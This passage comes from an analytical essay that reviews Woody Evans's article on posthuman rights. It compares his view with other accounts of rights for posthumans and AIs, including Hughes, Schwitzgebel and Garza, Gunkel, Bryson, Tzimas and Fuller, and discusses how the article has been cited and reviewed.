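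Evans had already asked this about comic-book heroes in general in *Why they won't save us* (2014). He observes that the X-Men could depose corrupt rulers and Superman could end human trafficking, yet they let these evils continue. He suggests they are conservative in the manner of Edmund Burke, who saw society as a contract between past, present and future generations that nobody may break at will. The characters who do try to remake the world are villains. One, the High Evolutionary, builds a bomb that would push all of humanity to a higher stage of evolution. Evans calls such a change "certainly unethical" without humans' permission.

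Evans gave a different explanation in a later essay, which the blog A Sense of Doubt reposted as *Because I Am the Goddamn Batman* (2020). There he calls Superman a posthuman and interprets Superman's restraint as respect for human liberty, even when that liberty leads to harm. He uses Batman, who polices one city relentlessly, as an example of the authoritarian alternative. Evans asks which of them offers the better way to govern "merely human pre-posthumans", and ends by looking for other possibilities.

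Respect for liberty is a good reason not to set off the High Evolutionary's bomb, but it is not a good reason to let people starve, since bringing grain to a town in a famine coerces nobody. A posthuman could therefore have a strong duty to give people help they want and an equally strong duty not to remake them without their consent. Evans's examples fit this distinction well, though he does not draw it himself.

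Evans comes closer to a principle when he writes that it would be wrong to leash a human or a god, or to let gods leash humans, but that people think it right to leash a dog to keep it out of traffic. He also asks readers to imagine that posthumans will regard humans as humans regard animals. If they do, the dog example is worrying, because a posthuman who foresaw dangers that no human could understand might keep people indoors for their own good and believe she was acting like a careful dog owner.

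To explain why she would be wrong, Evans needs to identify a difference between humans and dogs that would still matter to someone far more intelligent than either. He could say that a human can listen to an explanation and refuse, while a dog cannot. But that answer relies on the capacity to reason, and he has kept such capacities out of his account of who has rights.

Evans proposes treating posthumanism as a domain of its own, and he thinks defining it carefully will be vital. Humans would have more power in it at first. As posthumans gained numbers or influence, they might favour themselves over humans, as humans now favour themselves over animals. They might also find new domains in which to limit other people's rights. Evans imagines one who declares himself King of the Moon and makes everyone else his butlers. Humans would then have a selfish reason to write fair rules while they still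 have more power, although Evans does not make this point.

Bostrom is less worried about a conflict between two camps. He expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the range of ordinary human abilities. He also notes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but don't in a well-organised society. This is reassuring about moderately enhanced people, who would still need courts and neighbours, but it doesn't address the danger from a single being strong enough to overpower everyone else. Bostrom therefore puts the responsibility on whoever would create such a being, before it exists.

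## How does the article compare with other arguments, and how has it been received?

Evans never names the quality that gives a being rights. Many other writers on rights for non-humans begin by naming one, and their answers would settle some of the cases he leaves open. He says more than most of them about what happens to a being's rights when it has to live alongside others.

### Rights that depend on minds

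In *Saving Human Rights from the Human Racists* (2006), the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes argues that rights belong to persons, whether or not they are human. He calls the belief that only humans have rights "human-racism". The essay is dated March 2006, but Hughes probably wrote it in 2003, because he places the signing of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "55 years ago this December".

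Hughes finds three foundations for rights in the Declaration. The first is natural rights, which he thinks give little guidance because people disagree about which truths are self-evident. The men who first proclaimed such rights, for example, thought it self-evident that only white men were fit for full citizenship. The second is agreement, but people could agree that a right to chocolate ice cream for grumpy children is as basic as freedom from torture. Hughes prefers the third, that rights exist to reduce the suffering of minds and help them reach their potential. He takes his idea of a person from Locke, who wrote of "a thinking, intelligent being" with reason and reflection.

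Evans also draws on Locke, but he uses only Locke's list of rights, not his definition of a person. With that definition, Hughes can explain why a woman who becomes posthuman keeps her rights. She still thinks and reflects, so it doesn't matter whether her neighbours see anything human in her. But the definition also leaves some humans without rights, since Hughes accepts that fetuses and the brain-dead are human but not persons. Evans does not make rights depend on mental abilities, so he does not have to exclude them.

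Hughes's complaint about natural rights applies fairly to Evans, who simply assumes that they exist. But Hughes says less about why people can't use the rights they have. He expects it will take many more decades to build the institutions that would enforce the Declaration. Evans could add that a village or a congregation may still shut someone out after those institutions exist.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, manage without natural rights or a definition of a person. The two philosophers, from the University of California, Riverside, argue from two premises:

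- If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that justifies this.
- Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any such respect.

They conclude that some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that owed to human beings. They use "AIs" to mean systems that reason much as people do and can feel joy and suffer. Because the conclusion is about possible AIs, it does not depend on whether anyone has built one or how engineers might do so.

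Schwitzgebel and Garza add that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. In their view, a silicon body matters only if it changes what a being thinks and feels or how it relates to others. Evans says that robots share essential qualities with hammers, and Schwitzgebel and Garza would ask him which ones. If he answered that neither can feel anything, he would have a good reason to deny rights to an expert system, but that reason would not apply to a machine that could suffer.

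Their second argument is about the teacher whose neurons are replaced one at a time. If a small artificial part does exactly what the old part did for her mind and doesn't change her relationships, she keeps her rights. The same is true of each later replacement, so a wholly artificial being could have the rights of the human she used to be.

This also helps with the system that engineers build from scratch to be just like her, a case Evans leaves unsettled. Schwitzgebel and Garza would not give it a lower status merely because of how it was made, provided its psychology and relationships matched hers. But a full match is hard to achieve, because they allow past relationships to count and the new system never taught anyone.

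Their argument suits such machines better than it suits posthumans. It takes ordinary humans as the standard because people agree more readily that humans have rights than on why they do. But posthumans, as Bostrom defines them, have capacities far beyond that standard. Someone who wanted to deny rights to a being with no fixed body and half of another being's memories could easily point to a difference, and people would then have to argue about whether it was relevant. Evans at least considers beings this different from ordinary humans.

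Schwitzgebel and Garza are also willing to treat copies differently from originals. They think that if one being splits into five, each with all the earlier memories, and someone kills one of the five ten minutes later, this seems less tragic than the death of a being who never split. On Evans's account, each copy would have the same natural right not to be killed, though he could reply that killing one may still violate that right even if the loss is smaller.

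The two accounts are close on the duties of creators. Evans calls the posthuman the child of the human, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think people would owe more to AIs they had made than to human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children. Schwitzgebel and Garza also give designers two rules, that AIs should tend to provoke reactions that fit their real moral status and that designers should avoid making AIs whose status is unclear. Evans's posthuman who can't move or speak shows the need for the first rule, because nothing about her would lead a visitor to suspect that she might want to run for office.

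### Standing that depends on relationships

The view closest to Evans's is that of the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who think moral standing arises in relationships. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, quote Gunkel's claim that standing depends on how people treat an entity "in actual social situations and circumstances". A robot's standing would then depend more on its place in a household or a hospital ward than on what is inside it.

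Coeckelbergh and Gunkel differ in detail. Coeckelbergh still treats an entity's features as criteria, but only within a social relation. Gunkel separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and criticises all four combinations of answers. He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to ask instead how we respond to others when we meet them. The Sentience Institute, the research group where Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis work, summarises both men's writings in an appendix to the review.

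Evans agrees that relationships matter, but he gives them a smaller role because natural rights do not depend on them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do not rely on such permanent rights, which makes it easier for them to describe some real events. For example, Harris and Anthis report that the Japanese city of Nanto gave a household registry to Paro, a seal-shaped care robot, in 2010. Saudi Arabia made a robot named Sophia a citizen in 2017.

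These cases are awkward for Evans. He says that mere machines have no rights in any domain, yet he lets a club or a church create rights for whomever it chooses. His scheme gives no reason why a city could not do the same for a mechanical seal. He could reply that the registration was an empty gesture, as perhaps it was, but he would then need a way to tell empty gestures from real grants of rights.

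The relational view makes mistakes about moral standing hard to identify. If how people treat a being determines its standing, those who treat it as a tool seem to be right by definition. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objected in 2020, in a passage that the Sentience Institute quotes, that the moral status of intelligent robots "is not a matter of popular vote". Evans appeals to natural rights, so he can say that people who treat a posthuman as a tool are wrong about it.

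Coeckelbergh makes a related criticism in a review of Gunkel's 2012 book *The Machine Question*. He argues that Gunkel wants to escape human domination but still assumes that humans do and should control who receives moral consideration. The same criticism applies to Evans wherever he writes of humans "granting" rights to posthumans.

### Whether to create such beings at all

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts that people could build AI systems to which they would owe duties, but thinks they shouldn't. She argues that societies construct their own ethical systems, so they can choose the place of AI. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Sentience Institute, she concludes, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." A year earlier, she and two colleagues argued that it would be hard to hold an "electronic person" accountable for violating other people's rights.

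Evans does not ask whether anyone should create posthumans. Bryson's rule fits a posthuman who is created as a new being, but it fits badly when a woman becomes posthuman one implant at a time. Other people already have duties to her, so preventing the change would not avoid new duties and would restrict her freedom to alter herself.

In *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads* (2025), Themistoklis Tzimas also wants to prevent some beings from coming into existence, but for the sake of legal certainty. Tzimas argues that legal systems depend on a clear line between humans and "other-than-human" beings, with humans in the dominant position. Human rights treaties protect the "human family" without defining it, because lawmakers have assumed that they can recognize a human.

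Within that limit, Tzimas would allow informed adults to enhance themselves if it does no harm. Everyone should have equal access, because otherwise social inequality could become a difference in kind between people. Parents may use gene editing to prevent a child's disease but not to design the child. Replacing body parts, including parts of the brain, can preserve legal continuity as long as the person remains physically present in the world, but uploading does not preserve it. The teacher would therefore probably keep her legal standing if surgeons replaced her neurons gradually, but not if technicians scanned her brain and ran it on a computer.

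Tzimas and Evans both give great weight to whether other people can recognise a being as human, but they draw opposite conclusions. Tzimas treats such doubt as a reason to forbid the change. Evans also wants posthumans to remain comprehensible, but he insists that humans recognise their rights. Tzimas better explains why courts would struggle with posthumans.

But a ban does not settle how to treat a being who exists in spite of it. Tzimas mentions He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who tried to produce babies resistant to HIV by editing their genes. Hardly anyone would say that the resulting twins have fewer rights because the experiment should not have happened. The law would need a similar answer for someone who became posthuman through a forbidden procedure, and Evans's natural rights supply one.

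### Two bills of rights

Zoltan Istvan, founder of the US Transhumanist Party, took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the Capitol in Washington on 14 December 2015, five months after *Teknokultura* accepted Evans's article. Fuller (2016) reprints the bill's six articles in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*. The first entitles human beings, sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs and other advanced sapient life forms to end involuntary suffering, improve themselves and live indefinitely. The third protects morphological freedom, which lets people do what they like with their own bodies and intelligence as long as they hurt nobody else.

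The remaining articles are closer to a political programme. They call for precautions against threats such as rogue AI, asteroids and plagues, for governments to fund space travel, and for the law to classify involuntary ageing as a disease. Unlike Evans, Istvan plainly includes sentient AI, though the bill contains no test of sentience.

Article 2 contrasts most sharply with Evans. It forbids cultural, ethnic or religious perspectives from holding back life extension science through government policy. On Evans's thesis, Article 2 is itself another cultural demand, because a legislature that passed it would be acting on its own belief that longer lives are better.

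Steve Fuller, a social theorist at the University of Warwick, doubts that morphological freedom follows from Locke as easily as transhumanists suppose. Locke's social contract assumed that people are roughly equal. Their talents differ, but all are mortal and vulnerable, so they need one another. Posthumans might not need the rest of us. This is a problem for Evans too, since he derives rights from Locke and expects humans to share them with beings who no longer fit Locke's assumption.

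Fuller's other worry is about responsibility. Locke tied it to an individual who stays the same person over time, while morphological freedom is more about being who you want to be now. Suppose a deacon steals from her church and then has her memories and character replaced. Evans says that a deacon has responsibilities to her church, but he doesn't ask whether the person who wakes up afterward still has them. Fuller doesn't settle the matter either, but he suggests that transhumanists are closer to collective than to individual responsibility, in which case the church might seek repayment from the deacon's whole community.

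Fuller also considers how to represent uploads in politics. A thousand simulated people on one computer might cost about as much to run as one living human, and they might absorb one another's memories until it was unclear how many there were. He is tempted to borrow a rule from the British music charts, which count 100 streams as one download. Uploads would then have to band together to have political influence. The rule would make it harder to win an election by copying oneself, but it would also leave the retired teacher with a hundredth of the vote she had before. Fuller concedes that the rule covers only a very simple and extreme case.

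Gordon has since written a bill of his own, at the end of *The Robot Rights Manifesto* (2026). According to Seval's (2026) review, *John-Stewart Gordon (2026) The Robot Rights Manifesto*, the bill gives artificial beings responsibilities as well as protections, much as Evans pairs the two. Gordon thinks artificial beings should have moral status, and eventually rights, once they cross morally relevant thresholds. He emphasises intelligence, decision-making and self-expression. He also proposes several tiers of citizenship, adapted from Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's theory of animal rights. His proposals are far more definite than Evans's condition that a society must be able to recognise a posthuman's humanity.

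In a review of Gordon's book, Habibe Deniz Seval finds its comparison with animals plausible but overused. Animals gained moral consideration because people can wrong them, while Gordon's robots would earn citizenship because they can reason and act as moral agents. Gordon therefore uses animals as both a precedent and a contrast, as Evans does. Seval also notes that Gordon has not fully worked out his framework as law.

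### Citations and peer review

None of these similarities shows that Evans influenced anyone. Hughes wrote years before him, and Fuller does not list Evans in his references. When Tzimas mentions proposals for living alongside other kinds of beings, he names Chris Hables Gray's "Cyborg Bill of Rights" and Gunkel's robot rights, but not Evans.

Searches for the article's English title found no sustained reply to it and no scholarly work that cites it. The entry on the posthuman in a popular online encyclopedia does cite it, and credits Evans with placing posthuman rights on a spectrum with those of animals and humans. That is a fair description of his subject, since he compares all three groups and says that posthumans may have rights in more or fewer domains depending on "how human" they are.

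The entry is less accurate as a summary of Evans's argument. Evans uses the word "spectrum" for the way actor-network theory connects hammers, artificial intelligences and humans. His own scheme sorts rights by kind and by domain, so a posthuman could have every natural right and no civil ones. A single line from animal to human cannot represent that. The entry also leaves out his main claim, which is about access to rights.

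The searches did not cover the Spanish title, so they were more likely to miss citations in Spanish. Evans's university lists the English text in its repository as Evans (2015), *Derechos posthumanos*, and misprints the journal's subtitle as "Journal Of Social Movements And Social Movements". Similar names and titles add to the confusion. Steen Christiansen's piece *Posthuman Rights* is about the 2009 horror film *Splice*, Woodrow "Woody" Barfield writes on the law of cyborgs, and Dylan Evans is a different author.

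Woody Evans does not appear in the Sentience Institute's table of research on the moral consideration of artificial entities, though Barfield does. The table accompanies a review by Harris and Anthis, who searched four databases and Google Scholar in August and September 2020. They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294. Their search terms included "robot rights", "machine rights", "moral patient" and "suffering subroutines", none of which Evans uses in his argument. They judged the relevance of database results from titles and abstracts, and Evans's abstract mentions posthumans and animals but not robots or AI. They also excluded works that discussed artificial entities only briefly, as Evans does.

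His absence is therefore weak evidence about the article's quality. The same search missed Bryson's chapter "Robots Should be Slaves", which other authors had cited 183 times. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, found that researchers often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. An article about posthumans in a Spanish journal of technology and society would have been especially easy for them to overlook.

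The journal's referees must have read the article closely, but their opinions are hard to find. Teknokultura uses open peer review, according to its *Journal History*, but the link on the article's first page did not open. Readers would have to ask the journal what the referees objected to, or what Evans changed in the ten weeks before acceptance.
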